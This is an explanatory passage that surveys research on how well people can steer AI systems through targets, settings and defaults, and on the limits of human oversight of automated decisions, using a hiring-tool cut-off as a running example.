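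This matters for applicants whenever an employer relies on a language model to select a set proportion of them. Suppose the recruiter asks a model to judge borderline applicants one at a time and let 30 per cent of them through. If it behaves as GPT-4o did with A and B, it will reject them all. The partial lottery that Jain and colleagues tested would also need a proper random number generator rather than a language model. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it mostly picked 37.

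### When people do the steering

Nizam and Davis did not test with users. They set the targets themselves, and nobody had to review a batch of images, decide whether it was acceptable and act on that decision. They leave how people would specify targets to future work. Whether people use such settings at all is a separate question.

The study is still relevant to oversight because a recorded target gives an auditor a standard to compare the output with. Without a declared target, an auditor who finds that 69 per cent of the images share one skin type can describe the skew but can't say whether it departs from what anyone intended. The study cannot show that an overseer would notice a departure or be able to correct it.

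A close match also doesn't protect the people the images portray, who had no part in choosing the target. The system followed the heavily skewed target too, and Nizam and Davis warn that someone could use the system to exclude a group. The target may not even come from the user. If the user asks for "the real mix of doctors", a language model supplies the figures, and any error in them carries over into the images.

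For evidence about people, the best source is Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They point out that a disappointing result can have two causes, and separate them like this:

best conceivable result − user's result = (best conceivable result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − user's result)

The last bracket is the steerability gap. The researchers measured it alone by having a model generate an image, showing it to a person and giving that person five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. The model had already made the image, so any shortfall was a failure of steering. The test covered ten image generators, 277 people and 554 goal images.

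Separate raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60 per cent of the attempts. Practice helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Vafa and colleagues also had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people did. Much of what looks like skilful correction may therefore come from having several tries.

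The users' wording was only partly to blame. In 54 per cent of cases, raters thought the first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. People did better when they could choose between suggested variations of an image, with the suggestions tuned by training. Their last image was better than their first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when people rewrote prompts on the same model.

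These generators, which include DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are old, and newer ones may be easier to steer. But the people in the study had an advantage over most people who set targets, because they could see exactly what the right answer looked like. The recruiter, for example, has no correct shortlist to compare with the tool's.

### Side effects

A system that moves its output towards the target can also change something else. Nizam and Davis did not check whether their demographic wording also altered clothing, expressions or backgrounds, but *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) suggests that it might. Using five image models, the study compared images from plain prompts for cars, laptops and six other kinds of object with images from prompts that also mentioned age, gender or ethnicity. The objects changed most when the prompt mentioned elderly people or women. They changed least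 when it mentioned middle-aged or White people, so the supposedly neutral objects were closest to the ones generated for those groups.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure side effects in text. They asked language models to rewrite passages and scored each passage from 0 to 1 on four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each passage is a point in four-dimensional space, and a request is an arrow from the original passage to the user's target. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the model's output.

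They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or fell short along the arrow, divided by the length of the requested move. The side effect, which they call orthogonality, is the error at right angles to the arrow, divided by the length of the move the model actually made.

Suppose a passage scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality unchanged, but the model returns a passage that scores 0.6 on both.

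- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.
- The model fell 0.1 short of a requested move of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25.
- Formality moved by 0.3 when it should not have moved at all. The whole move was √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so the side effect is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

A user who looked only at reading difficulty would think the model had done three-quarters of what was asked, and would miss the side effect of 0.71. A side effect of that size is typical. The median was 0.718 even for Llama-3.3-70B, which had the smallest side effects of the models tested when each had one attempt.

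Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Side effects hardly improved, apparently in part because models treat properties that often occur together as if they belonged together. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when users wanted a text's difficulty and formality to rise or fall together, and 0.535 when they wanted one to rise and the other to fall.

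Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped, so the models can produce better rewrites but seldom do so at the first attempt. Chang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model directly on the steering error, using only difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its average side effect rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting figure for side effects is a little misleading, because before training the model had copied the original text in 13 per cent of cases, which causes no side effects but doesn't do what the user asked.

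The side effect can also be a loss of quality. Feature steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without relying on instructions in the prompt. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial version, Goodfire's Auto Steer, on two Llama models. The models answered 171 exam questions in one of 14 manners, such as humorous, empathetic or concise.

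Auto Steer produced the requested manner more strongly than a plain instruction did, scoring 3.34 against 2.98 out of 5 on the smaller model. But accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with the plain instruction, at 46 against 66 per cent on the smaller model and 73 against 87 per cent on the larger one. The smaller model's answers also became much less coherent with Auto Steer. The plain instruction did not measurably reduce accuracy compared with no instruction.

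Suppose a benefits office sets its chatbot to sound empathetic. The manager who chose the setting can notice the difference in a few test conversations and will probably be satisfied. A claimant who gets a kind but wrong answer about eligibility suffers the consequences.

The trade-off may be partly due to the particular technique. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports a newer method that averaged 84.1 per cent on the paper's measure of steering across nine models, compared with 80.3 for prompting and 74.8 for an older form of steering.

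### Asking to see less of something

Recommender systems differ from recruitment in that the person who states the target is usually also the person who lives with the result. Someone who asks not to be shown films in which a dog dies is the one who gets shown them if the system ignores the request. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders that keep a written profile of each viewer's tastes. They added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something, then compared the rankings before and after. They took the profiles from real viewing histories but wrote the requests themselves, so this study did not test live users either.

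Each ranking contained 100 films, of which 50 matched the request. Zhou and colleagues measured the chance that a matching film ranked above a non-matching one, which is 0.5 in a random order and 1 if all the matching films come first. A recommender based on a language model raised this figure by an average of 0.048 when the profile asked for more of something and lowered it by 0.027 when the profile asked for less. The changes were in the right direction and statistically clear, but a viewer might well not notice them.

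A second recommender ranked films by how similar their descriptions were to the profile. When viewers asked for less of something, it showed them more, and the figure rose by 0.047. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a topic makes the profile resemble films about it, whether or not the viewer likes the topic. If so, writing "no films where the dog dies" would make the recommender more likely to show those films.

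Requests about genres worked better than requests based on content warnings. For warnings, asking for less lowered the figure by only 0.017 on average, and by 0.001 for "the dog dies". To find out why, Zhou and colleagues added to each film's description whether the warning applied, and the average fall grew to 0.172. So the recommender could act on the request reasonably well once its input identified which films to avoid, and a clearer request would not have supplied that information. Stronger wording helped only slightly.

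### Stating a requirement or leaving it to the default

Despite these failures, stating a target in the image study clearly achieved something that the default would not have. For language models, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) directly compared stated and unstated requirements in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out others, and checked how often the output met each one.

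Models met a requirement less often when the prompt left it out, by 22.6 per cent on average and by up to 93.1 per cent. Still, in 41.1 per cent of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest, at 70.7 per cent, for format requirements, such as starting with a summary. It was only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Developers can also easily miss these conditional requirements, because most test cases will not trigger them.

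Defaults are also less stable. When the provider updated a model, the rate at which the model met a requirement fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when nobody had asked for it. The prompt had not changed, so nothing on the developer's side would have signalled a problem.

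Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but others failed without any obvious conflict. Newer models may handle longer lists. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing which requirements to state and testing all the important ones after each update, including those left to the model's default behaviour.

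## Defaults and whether people use the settings they are given

A setting gives someone control only if that person uses it. If the recruiter keeps the tool's default cut-off of 60, the software company has chosen the rule that sorts the applicants. Research on defaults suggests that people often leave them unchanged. Research on settings also shows that people may accept a system more readily if they can change it, even slightly.

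### How strongly defaults influence choices

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. Where there were two options, people chose the preselected one about 27 per cent more often, which seems to mean percentage points. If people are otherwise evenly divided, a shift of 0.68 standard deviations means that about 63 per cent choose an option when it is preselected and 37 per cent choose it when the other one is.

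Suppose 1,000 employers buy the screening tool and are equally inclined towards cut-offs of 60 and 70. With an average default effect, the software company's choice of default would determine the cut-off for about 270 of them.

Results vary widely around this average. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 98 per cent of the variation between results in the meta-analysis reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Even the positive effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the study features that researchers could code explained little of this variation. Some attempts to use defaults to influence vaccination, organ donation and financial decisions have also failed. Defaults tend to work better when people see them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a number that a specialist company has already entered could easily look like both.

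In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. A recruiter who is setting a hiring tool's cut-off and needs a shortlist by Friday is probably closer to the hurried group, though none of the experiments involved that task.

Some people leave a default alone because they don't know there is anything to change. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which 62.5 per cent of participants did not know that an algorithm selected their Facebook feed. Many had assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them.

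Others see the setting but don't use it. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put a slider next to a Twitter feed and gave people 60 seconds to browse. Only about 30 per cent of those offered the slider used it. Most of these people were looking at a feed built from topics they had just picked. In a smaller sample of people browsing their own Twitter feeds, people used sliders in 60 to 67 per cent of sessions, so they may be more likely to use them when they care about the result.

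A Twitter user who ignores the slider is the one who sees the resulting feed, but a job applicant has no slider and depends on the recruiter to have looked at the number in the box.

### Settings that do nothing

People who do use a setting may gain only a feeling of control. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues combined interviews with an online experiment on social media feeds. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether the controls worked or shuffled the posts at random. When a feed did not match what they had asked for, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even if the control was random.

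The original experiment found that a slider with no real function raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Hsu and colleagues, who include Vaccaro, tested the effect again with 762 American adults. Their working slider had seven positions, each showing threads with a different range of likes. The placebo slider looked the same, but each position showed a random seventh of the feed. Other participants had no setting, a randomly ordered feed with no setting, or a button that swapped the first two threads.

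The effect almost disappeared: Hsu and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.13 points on the 7-point scale, with a 96 per cent probability that the true increase was below 0.45. Even this small increase seems to come from the largest difference between any two groups, which involved the working slider. A follow-up with people browsing their own feeds also found little difference in satisfaction.

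The extra groups helped explain the remaining effect. If people simply enjoyed clicking, the swap button should have raised satisfaction, and if they enjoyed variety, the random feed should have raised it. Neither made a practical difference. People who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they expected it to improve the feed and therefore felt more in control. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. In the follow-up, people who had a slider but did not touch it also felt more in control, but were no more satisfied.

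Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason the original effect was so much larger. The 2018 experiment showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up posts that people could not otherwise see. In the new experiment, they could scroll for more. If that explanation is right, the original placebo slider was partly useful, though its label misdescribed what it did.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. But people can easily see that two lottery tickets have the same odds, whereas someone who moves a slider marked "popularity" can't easily check what it did, so a false belief about its effect could persist more easily.

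### Small adjustments and acceptance

The effect of adjustable algorithms has held up much better. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

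In one group, people had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32 per cent chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 per cent chose it. In a third group, people who chose the model could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73 per cent chose it.

The researchers then varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts in an online experiment with 816 people. When no adjustment was allowed, 47 per cent chose the model. When people could move forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, 71 per cent chose it in each case, and 68 per cent did when the limit was 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average, less than they were allowed.

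Later studies found similar results with other tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, 2021) asked 157 German students to forecast share prices. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time of day.

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they could not change its output | Chose it when they could adjust its output |
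|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants charts of how the model used each piece of information. The charts made little difference to whether people chose the model (64 per cent chose it with the charts and 60 per cent without). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, but being able to change the result clearly mattered more than seeing how the model worked.

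All of these people adjusted individual results, whereas a target-setter usually changes the rule that produces them. Gubaydullina and colleagues tested something close to this by letting a third group choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, one of the four factors in its forecasts. In that group, 58 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 44 per cent of those with no influence and 69 per cent of those who could adjust the output. With just over 50 people in each group, only the gap between 44 and 69 per cent is clearly larger than chance would produce.

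Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another study called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found mixed results from giving people control over the process. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to rely on the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving them control over both the process and the result worked no better than either alone. The study only partly confirmed the earlier findings on adjusting results, so the effect is slightly less dependable than the table suggests.

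### Better results for the wrong reason

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model, not because they were good at correcting it. In the bicycle study, people who saw every prediction and could change it freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 for the model alone. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of those 68 had access to its predictions, so some people probably did correct its mistakes.

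In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised their preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made their final decisions less accurate. They were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst.

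The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared adjustment with different alternatives. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, the alternative was that many people ignored the model and relied on their own, poorer judgement. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, it was to hand the decision over completely, so greater acceptance could bring less benefit and bad adjustments could do more harm.

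Greater acceptance can be a good thing. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people received algorithmic advice on identifying aircraft. Among both the general public and participants at the United States Military Academy, about 45 per cent rejected correct advice, and this was more common than accepting incorrect advice.

People accept an algorithm more readily when they can modify it, almost regardless of how much they can change, which is a problem for oversight. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the algorithm were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were. A company selling screening software could therefore win over recruiters by letting them move any score by two points. A recruiter who noticed the garbled transcript could then rescue the applicant who scored 69, but not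 someone whose score a worse transcript had lowered from 73 to 65.

### Whether platform controls work

Outside experiments, users often cannot tell whether a control has any effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a comparison group, none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

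"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent. The dislike button prevented 12 per cent. "Not interested", the button whose name most plainly described what the viewer wanted, prevented only 11 per cent.

Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They built automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. Neither the watching nor the clicking had much effect on the recommendations shown next to a video.

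The two figures measure different things. Mozilla's volunteers had long and varied viewing histories and rejected videos during ordinary use, while the automated accounts had a short history and clicked persistently. YouTube may also have changed between the two studies. A determined viewer can probably clear a topic from the homepage, but a single click probably won't be enough. Many people will not click at all. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

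Vaccaro and colleagues found that the controls on real social media platforms had little effect on how satisfied people were with their feeds. Users often improvised, such as by scrolling quickly past what they did not want. Newer systems that take requests in words do not necessarily follow them better. Zhou and colleagues found that one such recommender showed viewers more of what they had asked to avoid.

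### A choice of ranking in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer some of these choices. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. A platform that offers several ways of ranking content must let users switch between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

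Neither article requires the option without profiling to be the default. A platform can therefore comply even if most of its users stay with the profiled feed, and the research on defaults suggests that many will.

A Dutch case concerned the minority who switch. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a feed without profiling to the profiled one when they went to another part of the app or reopened it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve the choice and make the option easier to reach, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The court regarded the reset as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that distorts users' choices. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

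Whether a setting persists makes a large practical difference. Someone who opens an app ten times a day has to choose a lasting setting only once, but if the setting resets each time the app opens, they have to choose it more than 3,600 times a year. Whenever they forget or are in a hurry, the company's default applies. A setting that resets still lets users decide, but only in the narrow sense that the button works whenever they press it.

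### Defaults in AI assistants

AI assistants have defaults for tone, length, caution and other qualities, and users can change many of them by asking. OpenAI publishes its intended defaults and limits in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, made a warm, empathetic and helpful conversational style the default and explained how to adapt it. It also ranked instructions, and according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI's own rules came first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

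The same version set out when a model should refuse a request from a user or a developer. Users can therefore change a default such as tone by asking, but the precautions against harmful requests still apply.

Publishing the defaults tells users what to expect only if the models follow the document. Maginative reported that OpenAI had begun to measure how closely its models follow it. No document can cover every detail of an answer, and the details it leaves out can change after an update even if the prompt stays the same, as Yang and colleagues found with unstated requirements.

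The ranking of instructions matters most when the user is also the affected person. A claimant who asks a benefits office's chatbot about eligibility is the user, and the office is the developer or the developer's customer. If the office tells the chatbot to keep its answers short, the claimant may not get a full explanation even if they ask for one.

Users can also change an assistant's behaviour without meaning to set a target. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 responses from six language models to requests for advice. When a request mentioned that the user was autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Some of the 11 autistic people they interviewed found this affirming, while others found it infantilising. A user who mentions autism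 to get more relevant advice may not realise that it also makes the advice more cautious.

### Who should have to choose

The argument for making people choose is that a default often contains a value judgement that nobody has to defend. For example, a preset cut-off of 60 for job applicants implies a view about how many unsuitable people are worth interviewing to avoid rejecting a suitable one. If no cut-off is preset, someone at the employer has to choose one and can be asked to explain it. Nizam and Davis make a similar case for declaring the demographic mix of generated images.

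The argument against letting users choose is that it can shift work and blame to people badly placed to choose. They may not know that the setting exists or be able to tell what it does. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people blamed themselves for random controls is troubling because a company could blame the user's setting and the user might agree. A careful default can also be better than a hurried choice, particularly if the provider has tested it on thousands of cases and the user has seen none.

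Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. For someone choosing how to rank their own feed, a decent default with an easy-to-find setting that stays as they left it seems better than a compulsory questionnaire. An employer, however, is choosing for applicants who cannot change the setting, and it can demand information from the software company that an ordinary user could not. Leaving the cutoff score blank by default would at least make the employer responsible for the number. But it would do little for applicants if the recruiter entered 70 because it sounded rigorous, without first seeing how many suitable people cutoffs of 60, 65 and 70 would each exclude.

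## What a person needs in order to intervene

The recruiter set the cut-off at 70 and went home, and a garbled transcript then cost one applicant an interview. Whether anyone at the employer can put that right depends on what that person knows, wants and has the power to do. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, by which they mean oversight that reduces risk:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects.
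- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

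The first three conditions make a person morally responsible for dealing with the risk. The fourth is separate because someone can be fully responsible and still do harm. For example, a racist overseer of university admissions could overturn high rankings for people of colour. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, since overseers need different powers for a factory robot than for an admissions tool. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what an overseer lacks than for deciding whether an overseer meets them.

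Suppose the employer now asks a hiring manager to review the 100 applicants who scored from 60 to just under 70 and overturn any rejection that looks wrong before the emails go out. The recruiter and the manager lack different things they need in order to intervene.

| Condition | Recruiter who sets the cut-off | Manager who reviews single cases |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Affects all 1,000 results, but only through the settings | Can reverse any of 100 rejections, but cannot change how the tool scores |
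| Epistemic access | Can find out how many people each cut-off excludes, but has seen no applicant | Can read a transcript, but will struggle to see a pattern across groups |
| Self-control | Easy to keep for one decision | Harder to keep by the eightieth file |
| Fitting intentions | Wants a manageable shortlist by Friday | Wants the best candidates, which can conflict with fairness |

Testing several cut-offs on past applicants would help the recruiter choose a number, but it could not predict that a future applicant's microphone would fail. To deal with that fault, the recruiter would have to return to check the run, and would need a warning about poor audio and a way to hold the emails.

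Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager whose intentions can conflict. The manager must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, but cannot do both if the only way to prevent unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable.

Even a person who meets all four conditions has to get through several steps. For the applicant who scored 69 to get an interview:

1. The fault has to become visible to someone.
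2. That person has to recognise it as a fault.
3. They need the time and the authority to correct it.
4. They have to act.
5. The correction has to take effect before the employer fills the job.

If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier ones had succeeded, the applicant would get the interview only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An employer that adds an override button improves only the third step.

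### What policies ask of people

Governments often rely on human review without checking whether people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, such as a judge's freedom to disregard a risk score. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information.

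Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. An organisation can escape a rule against solely automated decisions by employing someone to approve everything. People with real discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to judge the quality of its predictions, which Green considers harder than making predictions.

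Human discretion can reassure a court without changing much. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only for conclusions they would have reached anyway.

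Green uses "human oversight" only for human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that a manager can review cases well, but it doesn't show whether people are any better at choosing a cut-off.

### Seeing the fault

A reviewer whose page shows only a score of 69 and the word "reject" cannot see the garbled transcript. Gaube and colleagues warn that even when the transcript is available, reviewers may miss faults because they have so many applicants and so little time.

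People check less carefully when they expect a system to catch problems for them. This is part of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the system did not flag, from errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect advice. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and followed a recommendation they would not have made themselves.

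Faults are harder to find in accurate systems. If the tool garbles 2 per cent of transcripts, a manager who reads 100 files will come across about two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the same point in a briefing for participants in an oversight exercise: organisations use only systems that are very good at their task, so an overseer has great difficulty detecting errors. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is reliable. A long spell without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

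One remedy is to have software choose which files a person reads. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, which leaves the manager more time for the others. But if the tool mistakes an unfair evaluation for a fair one, the manager won't see it.

### Recognising it as a fault

A manager who reads the transcript may still believe the score. If they see "69, below threshold" first, they could blame a broken answer on poor communication rather than a poor microphone. Sterz and colleagues describe the same effect in court, where a high risk score makes a judge more aware of information that fits it.

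A strict way to measure over-reliance on an automated system is to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes this method and cites a meta-analysis of clinical tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. In that analysis, incorrect advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26 per cent. If doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, that increase would mean about 25 wrong.

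Even experts can trust automated systems too much. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Green reports that police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

The existence of automation bias is more certain than its size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that evidence on time pressure is mixed. Training and instructions to verify the output reduce the bias but, on Green's reading of the research, do not eliminate it.

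Explanations are a popular remedy, but their results have been disappointing. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they do help when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A chart showing that the interview counted for 20 per cent of the score would not meet that condition, but a button that plays the recording alongside the transcript would, because the manager could hear the fault in seconds.

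### Knowing when to disagree

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve a system's decisions. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

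The differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A positive figure means the combination did better.

| The combination compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

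So people did better with AI than without it, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better still alone. A company can therefore describe the same experiment as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. For a manager who checks a tool that would otherwise run by itself, the relevant comparison is with the tool alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows how much relative skill matters. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was 73 per cent accurate on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people working with the AI 69 per cent, so their involvement made the AI's results worse. When classifying bird pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people working with the AI 90 per cent.

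There was room to improve in both tasks. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95 per cent of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). People who knew birds achieved most of that gain, but people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell when the AI was wrong. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, which would explain the difference.

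The hiring manager could resemble either the bird-watchers or the review-readers. Green assumes that organisations adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people, but an employer may buy a screening tool simply because nobody has time to read 1,000 applications. In that case, an experienced manager might still judge applicants better than the tool. But AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so human involvement probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

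The average also combines experiments with very different results. Decision tasks showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, though that gain on its own could be chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed the results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses artificial checking tasks. Participants in such tasks usually have the same information as the AI, while a manager who plays the recording has more.

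### When people catch errors

Green's survey includes an important exception. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite further studies in which operators identified automated systems' mistakes. They describe the research as mixed, which seems fairer than Green's claim that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms.

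One design that helps is to have people decide before they see the system's recommendation, a technique known as cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite evidence that it reduces over-reliance or improves joint decisions. But people like the system less, and the manager has to form a view of every file from scratch, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

Practising on known faults can also prepare a person to intervene. Sterz and colleagues report that people who encounter system errors in training can become better at spotting them later. For example, an employer could slip a few deliberately garbled transcripts into a manager's training files.

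A third design changes which cases reach a person. The system calculates a set of answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability, say 95 per cent. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that this made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The design works only if the system's uncertainty reflects the fault. A tool that scores a garbled transcript with high confidence would not refer the case to a person.

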